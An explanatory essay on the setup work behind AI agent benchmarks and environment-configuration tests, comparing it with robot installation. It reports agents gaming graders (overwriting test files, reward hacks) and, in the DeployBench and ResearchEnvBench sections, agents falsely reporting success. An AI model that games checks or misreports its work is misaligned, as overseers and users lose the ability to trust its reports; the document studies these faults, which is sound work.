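Demonstration replaces some programming, but the teacher's time is also setup. Recorded movements contain hand tremors, and people move slowly when they are teaching a careful motion. Researchers often combine several demonstrations to remove the errors, which takes the teacher longer. *DFL-TORO* (Barekatain, Habibi and Voos, 2023) presents a method that needs only one demonstration. Software first turns the recorded path into the fastest smooth movement the robot can make. The teacher can then slow down the parts that need care, while the software calculates how closely the robot must follow the path at each point.

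Another way to reduce programming is to give the robot ready-made skills, such as moving in a straight line, which a factory can reuse for different jobs. But in *Planning Method for Skill-Based Control of Robots Using a PLC*, Gaugenrieder, Balasubramaniam and colleagues (2025) wrote that a robot that finishes each skill before starting the next keeps stopping, which slows production. They reduced the problem by joining several movements into one continuous skill. They also wrote that control software still kept flexible manufacturing systems from reaching their full potential.

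Developers of general-purpose robot models hope to go further, by training one neural network on so many tasks that it needs little teaching for a new one. Whether such a model suits small batches depends on its success rate at the new site as well as the hours of teaching. Suppose that teaching takes a person 2 hours, that the same person could do the job by hand in 1 minute per part, and that clearing up after each failure takes 4 minutes. The robot then saves labour only on orders above a certain size:

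| Success rate | Human minutes per part | Parts needed to save labour |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.04 | More than 125 |
| 90% | 0.4 | More than 200 |
| 80% | 0.8 | More than 600 |
| 75% | 1.0 | Never |

Even at 99 per cent, this robot would not be worth teaching for a single part. The example also leaves out fixtures and safety checks, which might still be needed with a better model.

### How far does the comparison with software agents go?

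Robots and AI agents are most alike in the difficulty of specifying the job. A senior manager at a multinational told Berger and colleagues that the hard part of modernising a plant was usually that customers had not described and standardised their own processes, rather than the software. Connecting those processes anyway produced only "connected chaos". An agent moving a firm's accounts meets the same obstacle if the owner has not decided which records to keep.

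Access and checking also have to be arranged for each job. A robot has to connect to the machines around it, and an agent needs accounts and permissions that often only the client can grant. When manufacturers began selling "safe" robot arms, many buyers did not realise that the tool and the task also had to be safe. Sanneman and colleagues visited a factory that kept such arms behind Plexiglas because the parts had sharp edges. Similarly, a developer can test a model in general, but somebody still has to decide what it may do with a particular client's bank records and check whether the result is right.

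In other respects an agent has a clear advantage. It takes instructions in ordinary language, which is close to what the companies meant by programming the task. It also needs no steel frame or fixtures. Hardware had the greatest effect on ReconCell's setup times, so the estimate of 2 to 4 days once the hardware is ready is a better guide to software work than the 15 to 61 days recorded. But fixtures also help catch errors. In the headlight tests, faulty parts did not fit into them, so the robot could not assemble a bad part unnoticed. Without an equivalent check, an agent's user may need some of the time saved on setup to review the work.

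A company can also copy a configured computer and a file of instructions to a thousand agents at almost no cost, whereas a second robot cell needs a second set of hardware. Copying helps only with what the jobs have in common, just as circuit-board plants could share a setup only between boards with similar components. A copied setup might include the accounting software and a good checklist, but not the next client's decisions or passwords.

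A company can also pay for an agent by use, so it doesn't have to buy anything before it knows how much work there will be, which largely removes the Tesla supplier's problem. A small firm can try an agent on one job and stop. Its main risk is the time its own staff spend on preparation and checking.

The setup in the accounts example involves nothing like a fixture. The owner and bookkeeper would still have to agree what to move, and somebody would have to grant access. But most of the setup time goes on reconciling the books and exporting reports, which an agent might be able to do itself. If so, the history of robots is too pessimistic a guide. Otherwise, the firm is in much the same position as a small manufacturer that can afford a robot arm but not its installation.

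## What do benchmark makers prepare before the agent starts?

The makers of most agent benchmarks do the setup before the test starts, and the score doesn't include that work. Several research teams have described how they build coding benchmarks, and their descriptions show what the setup involves.

### From a bug report to a scored task

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) is a widely used coding benchmark built from material on GitHub, a website where programmers store and discuss code. People report faults in a program there as issues. A developer who can fix one submits a pull request, a proposed change to the code, and the project's maintainers decide whether to merge it. The agent gets the issue and the code as it was before the fix, and has to produce its own fix.

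The researchers collected 93,139 pull requests from 12 popular Python projects to find reported faults that developers had fixed. One such fault might be overlapping axis labels in matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. A script kept the merged pull requests that resolved an issue and changed the project's tests. This left 11,407, including 1,057 from matplotlib. The script took each task description from the issue. It included comments only if they were posted before the developer's first version of the fix, because later ones might give the solution away.

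Old code may not run with current versions of the packages it depends on, so somebody has to find out which versions it needs. The researchers read the documentation for each release of each project and worked out by hand the Python version, the other packages and the installation command. They did this for each release because a separate environment for every task, though the most reliable, would have taken too much manual work, and a single environment per project would not have suited the older releases.

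Many benchmark makers now supply the prepared environment as a container, a packaged system that runs the same way on any computer, as Kuang, Li and colleagues (2025) note in *Process-Level Trajectory Evaluation for Environment Configuration in Software Engineering Agents*.

The developer who fixed the overlapping labels had included tests in the pull request, so the researchers did not have to write any. A script separated these tests from the fix and ran them on the code without the fix and then with it. The researchers kept a task only if at least one test failed before the fix and passed afterwards. They dropped tasks whose code would not install or run, and tasks whose tests used a name that first appeared in the fix, since an agent could not be expected to guess it. These checks removed four-fifths of the candidates and left 2,294 tasks, 184 of them from matplotlib.

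To score an agent, a program applies the agent's change to the code and runs the tests. All of them have to pass, including those that check whether older features still work (a median of 51 per task).

In 2024 OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a smaller version of SWE-bench with 500 tasks. According to *SWE-rebench V2* (2026), three people rated each of 1,699 SWE-bench tasks for how clearly the issue described the problem, how well the tests judged a solution and how long a fix would take. *Coding Agents Don't Know When to Act* (2026) explains that the purpose was to remove underspecified issues and overly strict tests. Vague issues make bad test items, but the setup in one-off work often begins with a vague request.

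| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Report the fault | A user of the software |
| Select the issue | A script by the benchmark's makers |
| Work out the old software versions | The makers, by hand, for each release |
| Write the tests | The developer who originally fixed the fault |
| Check that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it | A script by the makers |
| Check that the issue is clear and the tests are fair | Human annotators, for SWE-bench Verified |
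| Fix the fault | The agent |

A matplotlib maintainer already has the software running and would need little of this setup, but a contractor hired for a single fix might spend longer on getting the code to run and clarifying the issue than on the fix.

The original experiments also show how much prepared information can matter. Claude 2, the best model in the main test, solved 1.96 per cent of the tasks when a search program chose which files it received. It solved 4.8 per cent when the researchers supplied exactly the files that the real fix had changed. When they also hid all the code in those files except the lines to be changed and their surroundings, it solved 5.9 per cent. The score tripled although the faults were the same. Coding agents now search for the right files themselves, and the best score on SWE-bench Verified had reached 98.2 per cent by late 2026, according to Mercor's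 *APEX Benchmarks*. (Mercor is a company that builds benchmarks and sells training data written by experts.)

### What it takes to automate the preparation

Because the setup took so much manual work, SWE-bench covered only 12 projects, and two of them supplied more than half the tasks. Vergopoulos, Müller and Vechev (2025), in *Automated Benchmark Generation for Repository-Level Coding Tasks*, tried to remove this limit with SetupAgent, a system that uses a language model to do the setup. It works in three phases:

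1. It reads the project's documentation and configuration files and extracts the commands for installing the software and running its tests. It excludes package versions released after the date of the issue.
2. It runs the commands in a clean container. If something fails, the model reads the error message and changes the commands, for up to four rounds.
3. It accepts the result only if at least 95 per cent of the project's tests pass.

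SetupAgent took about 30 seconds per project, but it succeeded with only 29 per cent of the projects considered for one new benchmark and 22 per cent for another. For the first benchmark, it installed 44 projects with the repair rounds and 11 without them. Vergopoulos and colleagues examined five failures. In four, the installation instructions were at least two links away. In three, the only documented way to test the software required its own containers, which SetupAgent did not support. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, so a current model might do much better.

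Projects that SetupAgent cannot install drop out of the benchmark. The researchers began the second benchmark with 8,000 projects. Of these, 2,377 had a suitable pull request, and SetupAgent could install 514. The finished benchmark has 885 tasks from 366 projects, which are probably the ones a newcomer would also have found easiest to install.

The choice of projects can change scores. One coding agent running on GPT-4o solved 16.6 per cent of a sample of SWE-bench tasks, but only 10.2 per cent of tasks in a new benchmark of complete applications, where the tasks needed larger fixes. With GPT-4o-mini, the same agent did about equally well on both. Vergopoulos and colleagues suspect that GPT-4o's training data included some of the fixes from the popular projects in SWE-bench.

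SetupAgent also relied on earlier human work. Many projects have configuration files that a server uses to build and test the code automatically after each change. SetupAgent could install 33 projects using only those files, and 15 using only documents written for people. Makers of newer benchmarks increasingly treat such files as the authority on which packages a project needs, according to *Advances and Frontiers of LLM-based Issue Resolution in Software Engineering* (2026). A firm with a one-off job has no equivalent unless someone has already done a very similar job.

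### Fitting each agent to the test

After building the tasks, benchmark makers still have to get each new agent working on them. When METR measures a model's time horizon, its staff first arrange access to the model and learn how it behaves. They then try it on a small development set, separate from the tasks used for the measurement. At this stage they choose a scaffold, such as Claude Code or Codex, and make adjustments to prevent spurious failures, which are unrelated to the ability they want to measure.

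The test consists of six independent runs on each task, about 1,000 in total. In theory they take about a day, but METR often has to restart some because its infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. Staff then check whether the model had a large enough computing budget and look for reward hacks, where an agent gets a good score without doing the task as intended. Several reviewers decide whether to change those scores. The process typically takes at least one to two weeks of calendar time.

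METR can spread this setup over many runs. If one person spent two full-time weeks (80 hours) preparing an evaluation that was then run 1,000 times, the setup would average just under five minutes per run. A firm moving its accounts has only one run and no development set, so if the scaffold can't read one of the bank's file formats, the firm finds out in the middle of the job.

### Many tasks in one prepared world

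Mercor's benchmark *APEX-Agents* (Vidgen, Mann and colleagues, 2026) uses the same setup for multiple tasks as well as multiple runs. It tests agents on the work of investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. This work depends on background files, so professionals created 33 "worlds", each containing the records of a simulated project. For each world, a team took roles such as partner and analyst, one expert played the customer, and they worked on the project for 5 to 10 days. Their emails, spreadsheets, reports and slides became the world's files, with an average of 166 per world.

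The experts then wrote 480 tasks, about 15 for each world. In one, the agent must calculate a company's price-earnings ratio, and the instruction specifies which share price and earnings figure to use, the date of the accounts and the number of decimal places. Agents can use applications such as mail and spreadsheets. They cannot search the web, because that would make results harder to reproduce, but each world contains every file its tasks require.

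Vidgen and colleagues do not give the total preparation time, so suppose that four people each spent seven eight-hour days on a world, or 224 hours. With an average of 14.5 tasks per world, that is about 15 hours per task. Experts who tried 96 of the tasks took 1.37 hours on average, so preparing a task would have taken more than ten times as long as doing it. But the researchers ran eight agents eight times on every task, or about 930 runs per world, so the preparation would come to about 14 minutes per run.

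A real client would need far less than 224 hours to prepare one such task, because a bank already has most of these files from its ordinary work. It would only have to find the right files, grant access to them and explain the firm's conventions. But it would be doing this for a single task, so it could not divide the time by 930.

*Introducing APEX-Agents 1.1* (Bennett, Vidgen and colleagues, September 2026) describes how the team reduced the benchmark to 240 tasks and prepared them more thoroughly. Some models had been giving several answers to questions with only one correct answer, and the automatic grader had accepted any response that included it. The new grader gives such responses no credit. Experts audited the tasks three times, and the team added missing information to the worlds. The team also installed common software packages in advance, which it identified by searching 26,302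 earlier runs for packages agents had tried to use, but a client with a one-off job has no earlier runs to search.

Bennett and colleagues say that better specifications raised scores overall. The new version still leaves the agent to find some of the context, because a firm's preferred method may appear only in an old email. Gemini 3.8 Flash searched the messages in 93 per cent of its runs. Kimi K3 searched them in only about 15 per cent, although it succeeded much more often when it did.

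Scores have risen quickly. On the original tasks, Gemini 3 Flash had the best result in January 2026, with 24.0 per cent. By June the best was 49.6 per cent, by Gemini 3.5 Flash, according to Mercor's *Claude Fable 5 tops APEX-SWE with a 20-point lead* (2026). Artificial Analysis' *APEX-Agents-AA Benchmark*, an independent version of the test, scored the same model at 47.1 per cent. Claude Fable 5.1 led the revised benchmark in September with 68.6 per cent. In late November, Mercor listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 84.2 per cent, Gemini 4 Argon at 82.4 and Claude Fable 5.2 at 80.1. Part of the rise between June and September came from better-prepared tasks rather than better models.

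### Why good test tasks are also good training tasks

A task can usually enter a benchmark only if somebody can specify it exactly, run it repeatedly from the same starting point and grade it automatically. The same properties make a task suitable for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a task many times and a program rewards the successful attempts. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues therefore argue in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* that any task exact enough for a benchmark is exact enough to train on. As a result, benchmarks contain the kind of work that developers can most easily train models to do, and scores may rise faster than ability on work that nobody can turn into a test.

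Kapoor and colleagues point to Harbor, a platform that runs agents in containers for both evaluation and training. Its makers had earlier released Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of command-line tasks, and were surprised when people used it for reinforcement learning and to generate training examples. Harbor's *Motivation* describes it as a framework for "evaluating and optimizing agents". Harbor can also run SWE-bench, and Bennett and colleagues released APEX-Agents 1.1 in a Harbor-compatible form. According to Mercor's *The AI Productivity Index for Agents*, the company sells more than 50,000 tasks built by the same network of experts that built its benchmarks.

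Shared platforms and suppliers make it easy for developers to train on tasks similar to the test tasks, so keeping the test tasks secret would solve only part of the problem. This sharing does not prove that developers trained on the test tasks themselves.

There is more direct evidence for SWE-bench Verified. In February 2026 OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) called the benchmark increasingly contaminated, which means that models had met its tasks or solutions in training. Mercor has also tested models on 50 new tasks of the same type:

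| Model | Original tasks | New tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 95.9% | 78.7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.5% | 82.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 82.9% | 82.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 77.8% | 78.7% |

Only the two Claude models did clearly worse on the new tasks, which suggests that they were familiar with the original ones. If the new tasks were simply harder, all four models should have done clearly worse. But all four scores on the new tasks are within four points of each other, so faults in some of those tasks may have limited how high any model could score. Fifty tasks is also a small sample, and Mercor has a commercial interest in showing that fresh tasks are needed. Its results for Terminal-Bench 2.1 are harder to interpret. Three leading models all fell by a similar amount, from about 84 per cent on the original tasks to about 46 per cent on new ones, which could just mean that Mercor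 wrote harder tasks.

OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement, but later reported that the pass rate of leading models on the benchmark's public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. The models may have improved that quickly at coding in general, or developers may have trained them on similar tasks. The scores alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right.

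For one-off work, the selection effect matters if it makes agents better at run work than at setup. Some setup is easy to train on, though. SetupAgent's 95 per cent rule can grade software installation automatically, and the pipeline Kuang and colleagues built to test agents on this kind of work also produces training data. It is much harder to grade automatically whether an agent and a client have agreed on the right records to move to a new accounting program. If training has left agents weaker at setup, the weakness should be greatest in specifying the job and smallest in configuring tools.

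### Faults in setup and grading

Makers can also prepare a task badly. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) assessed ten popular benchmarks with their Agentic Benchmark Checklist. One part covers task validity, meaning that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the task should test. Another covers outcome validity, meaning that the grader passes an agent if and only if it completed the task. Seven of the ten had flaws in task validity, and seven had flaws in outcome validity.

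| Benchmark | Fault | Effect on scores |
|---|---|---|
| τ-bench, airline customer service | Some tasks are deliberately impossible, and an agent that does nothing passes them | 38% for doing nothing |
| SWE-Lancer, freelance coding | Agents can overwrite the test files | Up to 100% without solving a task |
| KernelBench, code for graphics chips | The tests leave out many kinds of input | About 31 points too high |
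| OSWorld, tasks in the Chrome browser | Websites changed after the makers wrote the grading rules | 28 points too low for one agent |

On the airline tasks, an agent that did nothing scored higher than one built on GPT-4o. Errors can make scores too high or too low, so lowering every score would not correct for them.

Most of the checklist's remedies involve more preparation. Makers should specify exact tool versions, clear leftover files between tasks, keep the answers out of the agent's reach and, ideally, supply an automatic solver to show that the tasks are set up correctly. Applying the checklist to CVE-Bench, a cybersecurity benchmark, reduced the overestimation of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

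Zhu and colleagues also advise makers to freeze the environment when they release a benchmark. In OSWorld, 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks had stopped working properly, which freezing would have prevented. But freezing removes a difficulty of real one-off work, since a client's bank may redesign its website halfway through the job.

### Why makers prepare the tasks

METR makes its tasks self-contained to be fair to both the agents and the people who set the human times. If some of those people already knew the code, a task would seem shorter than it is for a newcomer, and METR would be comparing agents with a mix of people with and without prior context.

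Preparing a shared setup also makes results comparable, since scores would otherwise partly reflect how well each team did its own. In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2026) ran nine models on nine benchmarks, using the same software to manage every test. They found that earlier evaluators had tested four or more of these models with the same scaffold on only two of the benchmarks. On the other seven, a difference in scores might have come from the scaffold rather than the model. Setting up one benchmark could take a person a week, and the shared software reduced that to hours. It also helped the team deal with failures that had little to do with the models, such as an OpenAI update that broke several scaffolds.

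Finally, makers may want to isolate one ability. If an agent fails a job that includes logging in, finding files and writing code, a developer can't tell from the result alone which part to improve. *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities* gives the example of CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated visitors. Scores on web benchmarks have depended partly on how often agents ran into them. A developer testing how well a model compares flight prices has good reason to remove the CAPTCHAs. But a firm that wants an agent to book a flight can't remove them from the airline's website, so somebody has to deal with them before the agent can finish.

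## Can agents build a working environment from nothing?

Researchers have tested software configuration more than any other part of setup, partly because a program can check the result. In these tests, an agent gets an unfamiliar repository (a folder with a project's code and documentation) and has to make the project run on a computer with almost no software installed.

### What an installation involves

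*SWE-rebench* (2025), which describes a way to collect coding tasks automatically, gives an example of a language model working out how to install a small Python tool. The model has to settle five things:

1. The version of Python. The project's files list versions 3.6 to 3.10, and the model picks 3.9 as a safe choice.
2. The installation command. The developers' notes give one that also installs the tools they use themselves.
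3. The dependencies, which are the other packages the project needs. The model finds two in a configuration file and four more in the notes.
4. System software outside Python. The files mention none.
5. The test command. The notes give one that also measures how much of the code the tests cover, and the model shortens it to run only the tests.

This project's files contain the answers to almost every question, but many projects have worse documentation. *EnvBench* (Eliseeva, Kovrigin and colleagues, 2025) cites a survey in which 68 per cent of developers called incomplete documentation of installation and release a significant issue. It also cites research on reproducing results in natural language processing, in which people found that setting up the code was the hardest part and could take several hours.

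A command that succeeds can still cause a failure later. In *HerAgent*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2026) trace one such failure in DataHub, a project that combines Java services, Python tools and a web front end. The front end needs Node, a program that runs JavaScript outside a browser.

| Commands | What the agent does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Installs system packages and languages | Works |
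| 4–10 | Starts local services and installs Node 17 | No error |
| 11–12 | Installs the front end's packages | No error |
| 13–14 | Starts the front end | Fails |

Node 17 comes with a newer encryption library that no longer supports an old hashing method the front end's build tool needs. The agent installs Node at command 7, but the error doesn't appear until command 14. If the agent undoes only the last command, it still has the wrong Node and needs a dozen more commands to clean up and try again. If it starts from scratch, it repeats the first three commands, which were fine. The HerAgent scaffold groups commands into blocks by purpose, tests each block, and then saves a copy of the container, so it can return to the copy saved just before the block with the mistake.

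### Early results, and how they have aged

The first tests, including Installamatic and SetupBench, differed in what they gave the agent and what they accepted as success. Li and colleagues describe these two tests.

| Test | Starting state | Test of success | Best early score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installamatic, 40 Python projects | Code and documentation, from which the agent writes instructions for building a container | At least one of the project's tests passes | 21 of 40 |
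| EnvBench, 329 Python projects | A container with basic tools | A program that reads the code finds no missing packages | 6.69% |
| EnvBench, 665 Java and Kotlin projects | A container with basic tools | The code compiles | 29.47% |
| SetupBench, 54 project-installation tasks | A fresh Linux system | A command chosen for the task reports success | 57.4% |

The EnvBench scores are low partly because Eliseeva and colleagues removed every project that their two simple installation scripts could handle, which was 62 in Python and 309 in Java and Kotlin. If the best agent had also installed all of these, it would have succeeded on about 21 per cent of the Python projects and 52 per cent of the Java and Kotlin projects. The Installamatic score, by contrast, overstates success because it counts a project as installed if any of ten attempts worked.

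In November 2026 Li and colleagues reported new results on two of these tests, using HerAgent with GPT-5.4, a model from March. HerAgent succeeded at least once in three attempts on 92.5 per cent of the Installamatic projects and 90.7 per cent of the SetupBench tasks. Single attempts succeeded 80 per cent of the time on Installamatic and 73 per cent on SetupBench. HerAgent succeeded in all three attempts on only 25 of the 54 SetupBench tasks.

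An attempt on SetupBench took 21 minutes on average, and the model cost about 30 cents per task, so a user can easily afford several attempts. But retrying helps only if the user or the agent can tell which attempt worked, and agents often judged this poorly in the 2026 tests.

### The gap between installing and working

*ResearchEnvBench* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 44 AI research projects, all created since January 2024. The agents started in a container that had drivers for graphics processors (GPUs) but no AI frameworks or build tools. They could add files but not change the project's own code. Hidden checks then tested whether each environment could do what the project needed.

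| Check | Lowest agent | Highest agent |
|---|---|---|
| The project runs on an ordinary processor | 51.7% | 58.6% |
| The AI framework can find the GPU | 79.5% | 93.2% |
| The project runs on one GPU | 41.9% | 48.8% |
| The project runs on several GPUs | 34.4% | 37.5% |

The four agents were Codex with GPT-5.1-Codex, Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Code with GLM-4.7, and NexAU with a DeepSeek model. No agent was best on every check. (Each percentage covers only the projects that support the feature.)

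An installation can look complete and still fail, as happened with Sapiens, a project from Facebook's research group. Sapiens needs an image-processing package that loads without errors, but its training code also needs a component of that package compiled to match the AI framework. Codex spent over 12 minutes and NexAU over 10, and each built an environment of more than 11 gigabytes. Neither environment included the compiled component, so the project would not run.

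DeployBench, by a separate team, has a harder starting point. Wang and colleagues gave agents 51 research papers from 2008 to 2025 with their code, and a fresh cloud machine without even graphics drivers. The agents could not use ready-made containers and had 10 to 60 minutes per task. A hidden check then ran a small version of one of the paper's experiments. In one task, it ran three training steps and looked for the output files.

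| Model | Tasks solved, out of 51 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 26 | 51% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 24 | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 14 | 27% |
| Grok 4.20 | 6 | 12% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 4 | 8% |

Some old software needed code changes as well as the right package versions. SILT, a storage system from 2011, relied on programming interfaces that had since disappeared. GPT-5.3-Codex wrote a 52-line file to translate between the old interface and a modern one, edited eight other files and got SILT working. GPT-5.4 Mini replaced some names in the code but could not get further, and it correctly reported that the job was only partly done.

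*FDE-Bench* (Ding, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests deployment, which means turning finished code into a running service. It uses applications written for the benchmark so that models could not have seen them in training. Agents submitted configuration files for 136 tasks, and a program rebuilt each service from those files alone. The seven models solved between 52.9 and 75.0 per cent of the tasks, with Gemini 3.6 Flash scoring highest.

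*SetupX* (Zhou, Ren and colleagues, 2026) uses 100 Python projects from the EnvBench collection, graded by how much trouble an agent had with them in a trial (44 low, 37 medium and 19 high). One AI agent looks for faults in the finished environment, and a second tests each reported fault. Three specialised installation tools had success rates 23 to 52 percentage points higher by their own measures than by the agents' verdicts.

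The same pattern appears in all four tests:

| Test | Easier check | Passed | Harder check | Passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResearchEnvBench | The framework finds the GPU | 89% | The project runs on one GPU | 46% |
| DeployBench | No crash, missing package or failed compilation | 68% | The paper's experiment gives the expected output | 29% |
| FDE-Bench | Everything builds | 95% | The service meets the full specification | 67% |
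| SetupX, testing EnvBench's tool | No missing packages in the code | 90% | The two AI judges find no setup fault | 38% |

The figures in the first three rows combine all the agents in each test. Some drop is inevitable because the second check is always stricter, and its size depends on which two checks are compared. But the drop matters for reading older results such as EnvBench's. EnvBench judged Python projects only by whether packages were missing, so even some of the 6.69 per cent that passed may not have worked.

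### Agents that stop too soon

An agent that knows it has failed can ask for help or try again, but in DeployBench, agents chose to stop in 102 of the 181 failed runs and reported success in 60 of those. GPT-5.3-Codex falsely reported success 12 times. It solved 26 tasks, so even if it reported success on all of those, almost a third of its success reports were false.

These agents had usually checked the wrong thing. On AdaLoRA, a method for adapting language models efficiently, GPT-5.3-Codex installed the project's package and tested it on a toy model. The test passed and the agent reported success, but it had not installed the packages for loading and evaluating language models that the paper's experiment also needs.

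False reports were common in ResearchEnvBench as well. Three agents each made 16 to 20 false statements about their environments, mostly claiming that something worked when it did not. Codex made only four, but it often left uncertain fields blank, and the score does not penalise blanks.

Ding and colleagues also tested what a person could add. A junior engineer directing Claude Sonnet 5 solved 23 of 25 deployment tasks, while the model alone solved 18. With only one engineer and 25 tasks, the difference could be due to chance. The engineer also used Claude Code, a richer scaffold than the model had alone, so the engineer's help may account for only part of the difference. Nobody recorded how long the engineer spent, which matters most for deciding whether supervision is worthwhile.

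### Finding the step that fails

A pass rate gives a developer little idea of what to fix. In October 2025, Kuang and colleagues published a benchmark with process-level scoring, which scores different parts of the job separately. They took working installation instructions and had language models plant errors in them, such as a wrong file path or two steps in the wrong order. Because they knew where the errors were, they could score whether an agent recognised each one, described it correctly and proposed a fix that worked, as well as whether the final environment ran.

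The best system was Repo2Run, an installation agent, with Claude 4:

| Part of the job | Score |
|---|---|
| Recognising the type of error | 60.6 |
| Describing the error | 52.2 |
| Proposing a correct fix | 47.3 |
| Building a working environment | 22.9 |

The first score combines missed errors and false alarms, and the others are percentages. Kuang and colleagues conclude from the drop at the end that agents struggle to act correctly on a correct diagnosis. They found cases where an agent proposed the right fix but left it out of its installation script.

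Much of the drop may simply reflect the need to fix several errors, though. The instructions contained an average of 2.25 errors each. An agent with an independent 47.3 per cent chance of fixing each error would fix both of two errors 22 per cent of the time. That is close to the actual result, even assuming no extra difficulty in carrying out the fixes. The risk of failure also compounds over long installations in general, since a single unrepaired mistake can stop the project from running.

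Without tools, GPT-4.1 identified 90.6 per cent of the errors, but only a third of the errors it reported were real. It built a working environment in 1.5 per cent of cases, so listing possible problems evidently doesn't help an agent much if it cannot test them.

Planted errors may be easier or harder than natural ones, but human experts rated the tasks about as difficult as those in other installation benchmarks. Versions and dependencies also appear to be the main difficulty in natural failures. In HerAgent's runs, between 65 and 94 per cent of repairs, depending on the benchmark, were to project dependencies or testing tools. In FDE-Bench, only 52 of the 313 failures happened while building the software. In the largest group, 110 failures, the software built correctly but never ran as a stable service.

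### What agents waste steps on

In DeployBench, every model used more tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) in its failed runs than in its successful ones. In ResearchEnvBench, NexAU used about 20 times as many tokens as Codex, but both got 11 of 32 projects running on several GPUs.

Repetition accounts for a good part of the waste. After a command failed in DeployBench, agents read the logs or changed the command 53 per cent of the time in successful runs, compared with 36 per cent in failed runs, where they more often waited or tried the same thing again. Some of the repetition came from how agents used the scaffold. Gemini 3.1 Pro set a time limit on only 2 per cent of its commands, while GPT-5.3-Codex always set one. As a result, the scaffold often stopped waiting for Gemini's slow commands before they had finished, and the researchers counted this as a loop.

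Agents also repair the wrong thing. *EnvPilot* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent trying to install Nuxt, a tool for building websites. Nuxt needed version 20 of Node, but the agent used the operating system's standard installer and got version 12. When the tests could not find a module, the agent forced a reinstallation and reset the code. Neither action could help, because the module was missing only until the project was built, and the agent had not built it. It repeated itself without making progress until it failed.

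### Does experience make the next setup easier?

An experienced engineer would have known about Nuxt's build step. If agents can keep such knowledge, some of the work of setting up one project will help with later ones, much as Formic's robot installers learned from more than a hundred factories. Two teams tested this by giving agents notes from earlier installations.

SetupX stores each lesson with the error messages that should trigger it, advice in plain language, commands to try and a record of past results. One entry advises agents to resolve version conflicts within Poetry, a Python package manager, instead of bypassing it with another installer. Agents had received this advice 63 times, and the system counted it as helping in 37 cases and failing in 15. Before trying a stored fix, SetupX saves a copy of the container so that it can undo the attempt.

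Zhou and colleagues removed all lessons that came from the 100 test projects, then varied how the agent used the remaining lessons. The "irrelevant entries" in the table are artificial ones that the researchers added to test whether such entries would mislead the agent.

| Use of experience | Projects installed |
|---|---|
| None | 82 |
| A model picks three lessons from the ten closest matches | 92 |
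| The three closest matches, with no further selection | 86 |
| A model picks three, with irrelevant entries added | 88 |
| The three closest matches, with irrelevant entries added | 81 |

Lessons from experience helped the agent, but more than half of the gain came from choosing the right ones. When the collection of lessons was cluttered and the agent used it without careful selection, it did no better than with no experience.

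All these runs used Qwen3.5-Plus. Claude Code with the same model installed 73 projects, so SetupX's scaffold also made a difference without any stored lessons. Replacing the model with Claude Opus 4.6 left the score at 92 and cost more than ten times as much. Zhou and colleagues take this as evidence that the system's design matters more than the model's strength. But they did not test Opus without the lessons, so a stronger model may need them less. They also designed both the installation agent and the judges, and the agent runs a check similar to the judges' on its own work before finishing, which could favour it over its competitors.

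EnvPilot covers more kinds of software. Chen and colleagues turned 781 earlier runs into 667 lessons and tested them on 112 tasks in nine programming languages, none from the projects that supplied the lessons. A task counted as a success if the project's tests ran to the end, whether or not they passed. In the main comparison, the agent, using DeepSeek-V3, succeeded on 75.0 per cent of tasks with the lessons and 62.5 per cent without. Over three full runs, the averages were 74.1 and 62.2 per cent, and the worst run with lessons beat the best run without.

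More lessons were not always better:

| Lessons given to the agent | Success rate |
|---|---|
| 0 | 64.3% |
| 5 | 68.8% |
| 10 | 75.0% |
| 15 | 74.1% |
| 20 | 71.4% |

Each lesson records a problem, an explanation of the solution and the command that worked. Leaving out either the explanation or the command lowered the success rate to 67.0 per cent. Each of those versions seems to have been run only once, while three runs of the full system ranged from 69.6 to 77.7 per cent, so the exact size of the drop is uncertain.

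Experience could also do harm. On 25 C and C++ projects, the agent succeeded 68 per cent of the time without lessons and 60 per cent with them. The difference is only two projects, but a plausible explanation is that these projects use such varied build tools that advice from one may not suit another. On some very easy projects, the agent followed elaborate advice and failed where one ordinary installation command would have worked.

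The lessons improved reliability much more than they reduced the work. With them, the agent averaged 28 model calls per task instead of 30, but the cost of an attempt rose from 5.7 to 6.2 cents because the agent had more to read. Since more attempts succeeded, the cost per working environment fell from about 9.2 to 8.4 cents. In the setup model, S became slightly smaller, but each new project still needed its own installation.

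Both teams also tested public projects that use common tools, so lessons about Poetry or Node can help with thousands of such projects. A company's internal system may have faults that appear nowhere else, in which case the first agent to install it has no earlier experience to draw on.

### Are agents worse at setup than at coding?

GLM-4.7's developer reports that it scored 73.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, where the coding environment is already prepared. In ResearchEnvBench, the model got 48.8 per cent of projects running on one GPU and 37.5 per cent on several.

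The gap is smaller for GPT-5.6 Terra, a newer model. Mercor measured it at 77.8 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, and it solved 69.9 per cent of the tasks in FDE-Bench. In some FDE-Bench tasks the agent repairs a broken configuration, and in others it writes one from nothing. The published figures imply that Terra solved 80 per cent of the repairs but only 59 per cent of the new configurations. All seven models did better on repairs, averaging 82.0 per cent on them and 51.3 per cent on new configurations. A repair task resembles a coding benchmark in that somebody has already done most of the configuration. However, the two groups contain different tasks, so the new configurations may also have been harder in other ways.

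These comparisons are rough because the scaffolds differ and some models may have been trained on the SWE-bench Verified fixes. There is also no common scale of difficulty, and getting a research project to run on several GPUs may be harder than fixing a typical bug.

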